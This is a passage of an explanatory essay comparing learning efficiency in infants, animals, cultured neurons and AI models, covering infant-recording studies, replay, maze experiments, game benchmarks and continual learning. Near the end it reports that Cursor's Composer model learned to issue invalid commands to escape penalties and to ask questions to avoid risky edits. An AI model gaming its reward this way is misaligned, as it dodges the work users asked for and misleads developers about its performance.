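A team at New York University that included Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake trained a network on footage closer to what a child sees. A boy called Sam wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Scientific American reported that the researchers used 61 hours of the footage. It included 37,486 utterances, mostly from a parent, according to Washington Square News (2024).

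The method, which Vong and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, relies only on association. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the words spoken at that moment. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the words occurred together, and less alike when they come from different moments. If "ball" repeatedly occurs with frames that have a ball but little else in common, the network learns to produce similar lists for the word and for images of the object.

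The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It did best on things it had seen often, such as apples and cribs, and had trouble with knives. It also recognised some of the objects in pictures from outside the footage.

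Euronews (2024) put the recordings at about 1 per cent of Sam's waking hours, so he had around a hundred times as much experience to learn from as the network, which makes its result more impressive. Some psychologists had argued that children need built-in assumptions to work out what a word refers to, for example that a new word names a whole object and not its colour or one of its parts. The network learned what a few dozen common nouns refer to without any such rule.

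But the researchers made the task easier by giving the network the parent's speech as written words, so it never had to find where one word stopped and the next began. With a score of 62 per cent, it was also wrong more than a third of the time on words that had appeared in many scenes. Association over many scenes may explain how children learn their first words, but it doesn't explain how an infant can sometimes remember a word after hearing it once.

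### A thousand days in eight homes

Sixty-one hours is a small sample, so a network that fails on "knife" may have been trained on too few images of knives. A group led by Uri Hasson at Princeton University tried to record nearly everything, using cameras and microphones in 15 American homes, with 17 infants, between February 2022 and May 2025 (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*). The devices ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and collected about 1.18 million hours of material. Families could have any recording deleted, and they removed 297 hours in total.

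For the learning experiment, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, used one child from each of eight homes. Software found and transcribed the minutes when people were talking near the child, which gave between 6 and 27 million words per child. The researchers then trained a separate network for each child. They released the results in March 2026, and *Science* had published the study by early November, according to Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) in the Russian science magazine N + 1.

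Each network started with random weights and had two parts. The first processed speech in 20-millisecond slices and sorted them into 512 kinds of sound that nobody had defined in advance. The second learned to predict the next sound in the resulting sequence. A word is a stretch of sound that becomes predictable, so a network trained on speech that often includes "banana" will predict another "na" after "ba" and "na".

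The network received one day's speech at a time, in the order the child had heard it. The amount rose from 2 hours a day in early infancy to 8 hours by 14 months. After each day, the network trained again on stored speech, mostly from recent days. The researchers call this replay, by analogy with what brains appear to do during sleep. Training on the speech from 30 months of a child's life took 42 hours on one graphics processor.

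The network for a child the researchers call Coral learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 sounds of English within about 15 months. It missed only the sound in the middle of "measure", which hardly ever came up. The other seven networks each learned between 36 and 38 sounds.

The researchers measured vocabulary with a checklist of 649 common words. Every month, parents marked the ones their child understood. A word counted as learned by a network once the network had confidently predicted the word's sounds 15 times in speech it had not yet trained on. The children reached half the list at ages from 12 to 22 months, and the networks' learning curves were close to theirs. At nine milestones, from 10 to 90 per cent of the list, a child's fitted curve and the network's differed by an average of 22 days. With longer training, the networks learned thousands of words that were not on the list.

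The amount of speech mattered a great deal. With 70 per cent of Coral's daily speech, the network learned about 90 per cent as many words from the list as it did with the full amount. With 30 per cent it learned 80 words, and with 10 per cent, a little under an hour a day, it learned none. Replay mattered as much. The network struggled to learn words at all with one to five exposures to each day's speech, and needed 25 to 30.

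### What the matching curves show

The agreement in timing is less remarkable than it looks, because the researchers used each child's progress to set up that child's network. They chose how often the network corrected its weights based on the age when the child understood 50 words. They timed the rise in its learning rate for words to the age when the child knew half the list, so the network could be expected to reach that point at about the same age. They also picked the amount of replay, from 25 to 40 exposures, that gave the best match.

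The results that the researchers did not tune in this way are more informative. The steepness of the curves matched only partly, because the networks tended to start late and then catch up. Nouns appeared in much the same order in children and networks where there was enough training data, but both may simply learn frequent words first. A stronger test would be to fix the settings using seven children and then predict the eighth child's learning from the recordings alone.

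The figures for the children are also partly estimates. Parents reported what their children understood only until the children were 16 months old, so the later part of each curve is an extrapolation. The extrapolation puts Coral at 632 understood words at the age of two, while Scientific American gives about 300 for most children. Another child, Beryl, supposedly understood more than 150 words at eight months, which the researchers consider exceptionally high.

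"Knowing" a word also means different things for the child and the network. A parent ticks "cup" when the child looks at a cup or fetches one. The network is counted as knowing "cup" when it can finish the sound, though it has never had any contact with cups. Sam's network linked words to objects, but it was given the words and didn't have to learn them from sound. A child learns to do both, but neither experiment trained one network to do so.

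The speech was also easier than real speech. The recordings contained echoes, clattering dishes and people talking over one another, so the researchers had a program read out the transcripts in clean audio. The program used eight adult women's voices, one modelled on the child's mother, for all the speakers, including fathers, brothers and sisters. The synthetic audio didn't preserve the melody of the original speech, which may help infants find the boundaries between words. The study didn't test grammar.

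The experiment still shows that a network with no knowledge of English can find the sounds of the language, and then thousands of its words, in about as much speech as one household produces in two or three years. That had been in doubt. The network doesn't need billions of words or any instruction in what a word is.

The network's dependence on so much speech is a worse sign. Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year. The lower end of the usual estimate for children is 2 million, and with a fifth of Coral's input the network would have learned few words on the list, if any. Children in quiet homes may talk later or know fewer words, but they do learn to talk. A network with settings chosen for a quiet home might do better, so the result doesn't yet prove a difference, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment in a quiet home.

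There is also a plainer explanation for the failures than the researchers' own. By their formula, the number of corrections to the weights is

hours of speech × exposures × corrections per hour,

and the part that learns sounds needs about 100,000 corrections to settle. They chose the settings so that the network reached this number at about the time the child understood 50 words. With one exposure instead of 25, at the same rate, it would have made only 4,000. Cutting the hours of speech reduces the number in the same way. The network may therefore have failed because gradient descent takes small steps and had not taken enough of them, and not because it lacked anything resembling sleep. Training on each sentence once, with 25 times as many corrections per hour, would help to tell these explanations apart.

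### Something missing from the learner or from the input

Caroline Rowland and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constructing language* that children learn language actively and socially. A toddler points at a digger, hears "digger", tries to say it and gets a reply. A network trained on a recording of this exchange gets the word and perhaps the reply, but even with better microphones, it would still be learning from responses to the child's actions rather than its own.

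Curiosity blurs the line between the learner and the input because it belongs to the learner but changes what the learner hears and sees next. Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology added a version of it to a virtual robot that learned language while acting on its surroundings. The robot learned twice as fast with curiosity, according to *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026). It also made playful detours and grammatical slips like a toddler's.

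A factor of two is small compared with the gap in total words, but not compared with the factor of about 13 estimated above for basic grammar. The robot's gain could have come from better experiences or from better use of them. Researchers could separate the two by training a second robot, without curiosity, on a recording of everything the first one experienced. If the second robot did just as well, a good enough recording would be all a network needs. If it did worse, a network trained on even a complete recording of a child's life would miss some of what the child learns by living it.

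LittleLearner, a study from August 2026, trained models on primary-school material and found that neither further training nor worked examples got them past that level. Pupils do get past it, so the models may have lacked some means of building on what they knew, but the result doesn't single out a mechanism because a model trained only on this material may lack several things at once. Pupils starting secondary school have also had years of life outside lessons. And a model needs in-context learning to benefit from worked examples, which Choshen and colleagues note remains hard to produce in networks of BabyLM's scale.

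The evidence differs from one part of language to another. Recordings from one home were enough for a network to learn the sounds of words, provided they were replayed many times. A small fraction of what one child saw was enough for a network to link nouns to objects well above chance, and the obvious way to reduce its errors is to train it on more footage. A missing mechanism is most plausible for forming questions, because training on five times as much text made no difference. However, the networks that failed were small, were trained to predict the next word, and had no need to ask anyone a question.

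Replay is the clearest example of a mechanism that improved learning when researchers added it, but the amount of replay is hard to believe. If Coral heard about 15 million words in two years, 25 exposures to each would come to 375 million, nearly twice what Patel allows for an entire childhood. After a day with 8 hours of speech, the network replayed another 192 hours. To fit that into 12 hours of sleep, a child would have to replay speech at 16 times its normal speed every night. Either brains replay experience very fast, or they learn more than these networks do from hearing something once.

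## Evidence from living neural tissue: animals, brain recordings and cultured neurons

Recordings from rats show that brains replay experience quickly. When a rat rests after running along a track, cells in its hippocampus often fire in the same order as they did during the run, but about 20 times as fast. Each burst lasts only about a tenth of a second. If a sleeping child had one such burst every two seconds for 12 hours, the bursts would total 36 minutes and, at 20 times the original speed, cover 12 hours of experience. That is one pass through the day, whereas the networks trained on infants' speech needed at least 25 passes.

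Unless replay is much more common than this, brains must learn more from each experience. Neuroscientists have proposed several mechanisms for this that ordinary network training lacks.

### Fast and slow memory

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals need two memory systems. The hippocampus stores individual events quickly and keeps them separate. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly and learns what many events have in common. They argued that no single system can do both well. During rest and sleep the hippocampus replays what it has stored, and each replay changes the neocortex a little.

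They used a small network to show why the cortex has to learn slowly. The network had already learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly and a salmon can swim, before they taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly, but its knowledge of other animals deteriorated. When they mixed the penguin in with the earlier facts, it learned more slowly and kept nearly everything it knew. On this theory, the hippocampus can store a memory of the penguin after one visit to the zoo and replay it among other experiences until the cortex has learned it.

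The theory fits what happens to people with damage to the hippocampus. They have great trouble forming new memories of events, and they often lose memories from the last few years while keeping older ones, as if the cortex had not finished learning the recent ones.

Engineers have copied this mechanism more than any other. DQN, the 2015 Atari-playing program, stored its last million steps of play and trained on 32 of them at a time, picked at random. In DeepMind's tests, it scored 317 at Breakout with this store and 10 without it. Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland pointed out the parallel in their 2016 update of the theory. They also suggested that brains replay surprising or rewarding events more often than others.

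The update softened the claim that the cortex always learns slowly. In a 2007 experiment by Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues, rats spent weeks learning where in an arena to find six flavours of food. They then learned where to find two new flavours after one trial each, and two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember these locations. New facts that fit into existing knowledge seem to require far less replay, which is another example of earlier learning speeding up later learning.

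### A lasting change after one event

Hebb's rule relies on repetition, so it is poorly suited to storing something that happens once. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported a faster process, by which a place cell could acquire this response from a single event.

As a mouse runs along a track, a silent cell receives weak signals from other cells that already respond to places on the track. A strong electrical signal called a plateau potential, lasting a few tenths of a second, may then arise in the silent cell's branches. Synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after this signal become stronger. On the next lap, the same inputs are strong enough to make the cell fire. This process is called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. The review *The plasticity of pyramidal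 neurons in the behaving brain* (2024) contrasts it with Hebb's rule because it can act in one trial and doesn't require the connected cells to fire together.

Because the process reaches back several seconds, the cell starts to fire before the mouse gets to the spot. If it reaches back two seconds and the mouse runs at 20 centimetres a second, the response begins 40 centimetres early, soon enough to be useful as a prediction. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022) confirmed that how far ahead the cell fires depends on the mouse's speed, and found that silent cells began responding to particular places within a single lap. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) provided causal evidence in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*. They used light to switch on individual cells while mice were at chosen places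 in a virtual environment, and the cells kept responding to those places afterwards.

This differs from gradient descent, which would change the weights only slightly. It also partly answers the objection that synapses can't connect events far apart in time, although it connects events separated by seconds, not hours. But the cell learns so fast because its inputs already represent places, and one cell's new response is much less than an animal's knowledge of a route.

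A computer can make a lasting record of a single event more easily than a brain can, by adding a line to a table. DeepMind's Neural Episodic Control (2017) stored situations this way, along with the scores that followed them, and learned Atari games from much less play than DQN. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* (2023) used the hippocampal rule itself to store memories in a simulated network. Turning such records into general knowledge without damaging existing knowledge is harder for machines.

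### Which connections to correct

When a prediction fails, a learner has to work out which of its connections were responsible. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it by sending the error backwards through the network, multiplying it by the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Synapses work in one direction, so to do the same a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. An artificial network also calculates its output first and then uses a stored record of every unit's activity to correct its weights, whereas a brain acts and learns at the same time.

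These objections may not be decisive. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a circuit of cortical neurons, some of which carry error signals, that could approximate backpropagation while learning continuously.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, propose that brains learn by a different and better method than backpropagation, which they call prospective configuration. In their account, neurons first settle into the activity that would have produced the right answer, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time.

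In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose, with invented figures, that seeing the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and that every weight and activity starts at 1. The correct output is now 0 for the sound and still 1 for the smell.

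Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound. It also lowers the weight from the river to the hidden unit, because that weight contributed to the error too, and this weakens the prediction of the smell. In prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity h first moves to the best compromise among the river, the silence and the smell, the value that minimises

(h − 1)² + (h − 0)² + (h − 1)²,

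which is 2/3. At that level the hidden unit would predict too little smell, so the weight to the smell increases and makes up for most of the loss. The table shows the predictions after one correction, with learning rates (0.2 and 0.5) that reduce the sound by about the same amount.

| | Sound of water | Smell of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
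| After prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| What the bear observed | 0 | 1 |

In simulations by Song and colleagues, networks that learned this way did better when they had few examples or had to correct their weights after each one. They also forgot less when they alternated between two sets of clothing pictures. The advantage grew with the number of layers. The theory also explains some human behaviour. In one experiment, people learned to move a stick against a push that went one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. Pairing the "blue" push with a red background then changed how people moved on blue, even though no blue was shown during the pairing. A small network that settled first showed the same change, but one trained by backpropagation did not.

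The fit to human behaviour is suggestive, but other learning rules might produce it too. Settling takes extra computation, though later versions that change the weights while the activity is still settling run about as fast as backpropagation. The simulated networks were tiny compared with a language model, so these results don't show how much data the method would save at that scale.

### What the brain counts as a reward

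Adam Marblestone puts more weight on the brain's inherited loss functions than on its learning rule. He thinks evolution built much of what we inherit into what the brain tries to achieve. Older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain inherited circuits that respond to things like pain, sugar, a friendly face or a small scuttling shape. The cortex learns to predict when these circuits will respond. Somebody who hears "there's a spider on your back" therefore flinches, although no gene could specify a reaction to an English sentence. On this account, which draws on Byrnes's work, a modest number of inherited circuits can guide much of what the brain learns.

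Language models have a single objective throughout pretraining, whereas different brain regions could have different objectives, and these could change as a child grows.

Animals and reinforcement learning programs may learn from rewards in much the same way. Many dopamine-releasing brain cells respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Many reinforcement learning programs use this same difference to correct their estimates. The programs usually have far fewer kinds of reward than animals do, but developers can add more, as they do when they reward a program for novelty.

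Experiments on escaping mice support the idea that inherited preferences reduce how much experience an animal needs. According to *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* (2022), mice learned the layout of a new arena by exploring it before facing any threat. When a threat came, they tended to take the shortest route to shelter. They had to learn where the routes went, but they didn't have to learn that shorter routes are better, which would have been dangerous to learn by trial and error.

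### Ten drinks of water

The clearest measurement of fast learning in animals comes from a maze experiment at the California Institute of Technology. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and left the mouse alone overnight. Ten of the 20 mice were thirsty, and one dead end had a spout that gave a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. To reach it from the entrance, a mouse had to make six correct choices in a row, each among three options, counting turning back.

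All ten thirsty mice found the water within 34 minutes. After about ten drinks they could usually get there with few mistakes, and late in the night about three quarters of their trips had none. When the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees, three of the four mice tested still went straight to the water, so they weren't simply following a scent trail. Most mice found the way home without practice. On their first trip, they went to the far end of the maze and then straight back to the exit, mainly along corridors they had not used on the way in.

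Rosenberg and colleagues compared this with a common laboratory task in which a mouse must turn a small wheel to the right when a light appears on the left. A choice among three equally likely options carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, so the route to the water contains 9.5 bits. Mice learned the route from about 10 rewards. The wheel task contains one bit and takes about 5,000 rewards, so the mice learned nearly 5,000 times as much per reward in the labyrinth.

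Mice in both tasks had the same synapses and brain structures, yet the wheel task made them look thousands of times less efficient at learning than the tunnel task did. Burrowing animals have good reason to be prepared for tunnels but not for wheels. Someone who had seen only the wheel experiments might conclude that mice learn as slowly as DQN did. A gap of thousands of times between a person and a network therefore doesn't show on its own that they learn by different mechanisms.

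Counting only rewards also makes the mice seem to learn faster than they did. They made about 2,000 choices an hour and learned something about the maze from every corridor they ran along. A simple program that recorded which corridor led where could plan the shortest route after a single reward. But the program would have an easier task than the mouse if someone told it which junction it had reached, because the mouse has to work that out in the dark, among nearly identical junctions.

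The mice had a drive to collect this information. Mice with plenty of water in their cages still spent 44 per cent of the night in the maze, even though it offered them no reward. They found new dead ends about 1.7 times as efficiently as an animal turning at random would. Most of this advantage came from a few simple habits, such as rarely turning back and alternating left and right turns. The habits varied so little from one mouse to another that Rosenberg and colleagues suspect they are inherited.

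At least five of the ten thirsty mice also improved suddenly. After about 35 minutes in the maze, one began making long, direct trips to the water five times as often. Such jumps are hard to explain if each reward adds a little to a habit. But they don't rule out gradual changes inside the brain, since an artificial network's performance can also jump during training even though each correction to its weights is small.

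### The same ability without the hippocampus

A more recent experiment weakens the link between fast learning and the hippocampus. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, tested mice in a rearrangeable three-dimensional labyrinth. Ordinary mice learned a complex route after a few rewards and then did well on similar mazes. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could do the same, and they remembered the task for weeks. Their main weakness was inefficient exploration, which delayed their learning. In an earlier maze experiment by the same group, mutants took about three times as long as ordinary mice to solve their first maze.

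This doesn't refute the theory of two memory systems, which is mainly about how mammals store events and build general knowledge from them. Mice born without these structures may also have developed differently. But the result shows that neither the hippocampus nor its one-trial plasticity is necessary for learning a route from a few rewards. Computer models of the mice suggest that they learned much of the layout before they found any reward. Building a model of one's surroundings may therefore matter more than which tissue builds it.

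GPT-6 Astra also learns unfamiliar games quickly, although it has no hippocampus and no dopamine, so fast learning on that kind of task is possible without the mechanisms brains use. But unlike even a mutant mouse, which remembers the maze for weeks, Astra stores nothing about the game in its weights.

Mice also get better at learning mazes in general, which resembles meta-learning in networks. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026), eight mice learned four mazes one after another. In the fourth, they completed many trials per session from the start, though they still needed practice to eliminate unnecessary steps.

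### Learning games in a brain scanner

Animal experiments can show that learning is fast, but they rarely show what an animal has concluded. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 32 people while they learned Atari-style games. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a rough measure of brain activity. For each person's game, the researchers calculated which rules EMPA, the program that learns explicit rules, would have inferred at each moment. They looked for brain activity that corresponded to those rules or changed when the rules did.

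Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reflected the current rules. Signals appeared there and in visual areas at the back of the brain when EMPA would have revised a rule. EMPA accounted for the activity better than a deep reinforcement learning program. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the front of the brain uses its current theory to predict what will appear on the screen, and that surprises in the visual areas lead to revisions.

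Deep reinforcement learning does better at explaining experienced players. *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (2025) used it to predict the key presses of 23 people who had already practised three arcade games, and newer networks predicted them more accurately than the original DQN. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (2026) found similarities between the internal features of such networks and players' brain activity. The results are compatible if people first work out the rules and later react to the screen without thinking about the rules, because reasoning through them would be too slow.

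A better fit also shows only which of the programs tested was closest, not that the brain works in a similar way. Researchers have since added frontier reasoning models to a comparison of this kind, using brain scans of people learning new games. These models matched people's behaviour more closely than deep reinforcement learners or a program that learned explicit theories did. This is evidence that ordinary training can produce learning that resembles a person's in observable behaviour.

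### Pong in a dish

If brains owe their advantage to living neurons themselves, even a small culture of neurons might learn faster than a program. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew cortical cells from mice and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, about a million cells to a chip. They connected the system, which they called DishBrain, to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a ball.

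Eight electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated its distance. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses. Based on a theory called the free energy principle, the researchers expected the cells to adjust their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

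Across 399 sessions, the playing cultures kept the ball in play longer in the last 15 minutes than in the first 5. Resting cultures, chips without cells and a paddle driven by random noise didn't improve in this way. In a second experiment, cultures that received silence after a miss, or no feedback at all, didn't improve significantly either, so the feedback seems to have caused the improvement.

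The skill was modest, however. The human cells ended up ahead of the controls, but they started out worse, so some of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Performance also didn't build up significantly over three days of testing, although one would expect it to if the cells had retained what they learned.

Many neuroscientists objected to the group's claims about these results, and thirty of them signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the cultures' behaviour "simple" circuit responses. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original study defined as being responsive to sensory impressions. The choice of word doesn't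 affect the measurements, but moving a paddle in response to pulses is a very small part of what people mean by learning a game.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) then compared the cultures with three reinforcement learning programs, DQN, A2C and PPO. A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the programs also got 70. The researchers trained 150 copies of each program and tried three ways of describing the game to them. The cultures had longer average rallies than every program, and only the cultures lengthened their average rally significantly during the session.

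When the researchers let the programs that worked from the screen image continue for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. A culture playing continuously at its usual pace would need about 48 hours to complete 10,000 rallies, and nobody knows how well it would play by then. The cultures also did not win on every measure within the 70 rallies. When the programs received only the ball's position, A2C had a larger share of long rallies in the last 15 minutes than the human cells did.

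The programs also had handicaps that aren't inherent to neural networks. In one version of the test, they received only the changes in the positions of the ball and paddle since the previous moment, which aren't enough to tell where either one is. The networks for the two simpler descriptions had no hidden layers, and all three methods date from 2017 or earlier. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning with a world model can need less data, and leave it for future work.

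The cells and the programs may also have differed in previous experience. The 24 cultures played 262 sessions, about 11 each, so most sessions used cells that had played before, while every copy of a program started from random weights. If the cells retain little from day to day, this gave them only a small advantage, but they then also lack the lasting memory that helps make a brain's learning useful.

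A fairer test would use new cultures, give the programs the same information as the cells, and include a program that learns a world model, as EfficientZero V2 does. Khajehnejad and colleagues came closer to this by testing another program, based on the same theory as the feedback in the dish, that took into account what would have happened if it had acted differently. This program learned faster than the standard ones, so at least part of the cultures' lead came from the choice of comparison programs.

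## What systems in use show: learning on the job, and what machines do that people cannot

A new employee may need months of help before becoming useful, and a few years later knows things about the job that nobody has written down. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that people start out lacking a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it through continual learning. A deployed language model normally can't do this because its weights are fixed. Anything it learns about a company has to fit in its current input or its saved notes.

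In the same interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A defender of the models can reply that this compares the wrong stages. If pretraining corresponds to childhood, then an adult's first day in a job should be compared with in-context learning, which is what a trained model learns from its input. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar video games fits this view. But this comparison covers only the start of a job, and an employee still remembers the first day six months later.

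### Learning from a manual

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and at Fudan University, tests the first-day kind of learning directly. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that was very unlikely to have appeared in pretraining, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an invented product. In one, a model reads the documentation for a fictional drone delivery system and has to turn an operator's requests into exact commands. Each set averages about 10,000 tokens and includes everything needed for its tasks, of which there are 1,899 in total. The experts took around 20 hours to prepare each set and its tasks.

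The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 per cent. Without the material, a model solved less than 1 per cent, so the tasks depend on reading it. The models did worst, at 11.8 per cent, when they had to work out a law from experimental data or reason about a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from ignoring information in the material.

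The scoring makes these figures look worse than they are. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a checklist, and the average checklist has about 17. A model that met each requirement 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only

0.92¹⁷ ≈ 24 per cent

of the tasks. Real mistakes tend to come together, so this is only a rough guide, but a model could score 24 per cent and still get most of each answer right. Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as something people do naturally. To compare the two, one would need the scores of people who had the same manual, the same checklist and a limited time to read.

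Scores had not clearly risen by the summer. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects test results, listed only one score, the 20.5 per cent MiniMax reported for its M3 model. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods of helping models with the same tasks and found that they worked little better than simply supplying the full text. Neither result covers the strongest models of late 2026, which have improved a great deal on a test of learning from practice.

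### Practice with a notebook

That test uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test. A model gets the rulebook and plays ten times, and its score is the better of the last two playthroughs. For most models, the software summarises the record whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, so a model keeps specific details only if it writes them down. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 250,000 tokens would cover about twelve working days in an office.

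In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that three leading models showed no improvement over up to 30 playthroughs. A player builds a deck before each game, and the choice can double the highest possible score, yet every model used the same type of deck for at least half of its practice games. The models also lost too many cards to a penalty called fatigue, which shortens the game. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models had trouble applying advice as well as discovering it. A written strategy guide gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

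The picture changed within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning as

best of two games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice.

The gain from practice had been zero or negative for the models of July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. On average, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the median person in a group who had played under similar conditions. For this group, Epoch AI had recruited 15 people from its researchers' contacts, paid them $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and excluded two who left early.

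Part of Astra's jump came from a single card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found it too. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure more than the discovery of one trick. The ban is reasonable for a test of broad learning, but finding the trick was also learning from experience, and earlier models had used the card without exploiting its potential.

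Outside auditors found that the July models often left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategies. Better note-taking seems to explain much of the later progress, since the weights stayed fixed throughout. More elaborate software doesn't always help. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tested twelve systems on 301 tasks in six sequences, where experience from earlier tasks should help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first using plain in-context learning. Inside Claude Code, a programming harness, the same model gained exactly as much from experience, but scored slightly lower and cost more.

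Models can now get better at a task over tens of hours of play by keeping notes. A person who has played a game for months no longer needs notes for most of it, and nobody has shown that a growing set of notes can replace that familiarity over years of work.

### Changing the weights after release

A developer could instead train the model on its notes or the employer's handbook, but training on a single document teaches a language model surprisingly little. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) explains that models get their understanding of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, from millions of tutorials, answers and programs rather than from the paper that introduced it. A model can often use a document in its input straight away, but to get the same knowledge into the weights, a developer would need many varied texts that apply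 it.

New training can also damage old skills. Continual-learning methods try to prevent this, and one of the best known, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, makes important weights harder to change. During training on a new task, it minimises

L_new + k · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight, and k sets the strength of the protection. Suppose that a weight is at 0 and that the new task alone would move it to 1, with a loss of (w − 1)². The weight will settle at 1/(1 + kF). If kF is 0.1, it moves to 0.91, and if kF is 9, it moves only to 0.1. The network learns the new task mainly with weights that the old one hardly uses, which works until it runs out of them.

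Continual-learning methods already help in narrow jobs. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used data from the engineering company Bosch, which introduced new product configurations over five years while older ones stayed in production. The programs had to predict maintenance needs for all 25 configurations, although the machines produced too much data to keep. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining and a separate model for each configuration. The task was one kind of prediction from a steady stream of sensor readings, whereas an office worker has to learn many unrelated things from a few remarks.

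At least one widely used language model learns from its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains Composer, a model that writes code. The company releases a version, collects users' reactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights and checks the result for new faults. The cycle takes about five hours. Compared with the earlier version, the share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor had used a similar method for a model that suggests code as a programmer types. The new version of that model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

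These gains took a great deal of experience. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, and one billion tokens is about 750 million words, nearly four times Patel's estimate for a person's first eighteen years. The feedback is also noisy, so the method needs large batches to show any progress. A junior programmer could improve by a few per cent after one frank conversation with a colleague. The programmer also learns how one team likes its code, while Composer learns what suits its users on average. Jackson and colleagues are looking for ways to adapt the model to particular organisations.

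Composer also learned unwanted behavior. At first, the company threw away examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model could therefore avoid a penalty on a hard task by issuing one, and training made such commands more common. Later, the model began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A new employee can also learn to dodge work, but usually knows that the employer didn't intend this.

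### Hundreds of experts for each skill

Models still learn most new skills before release, from examples that companies buy. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to produce exemplary market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who complete sample tasks, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

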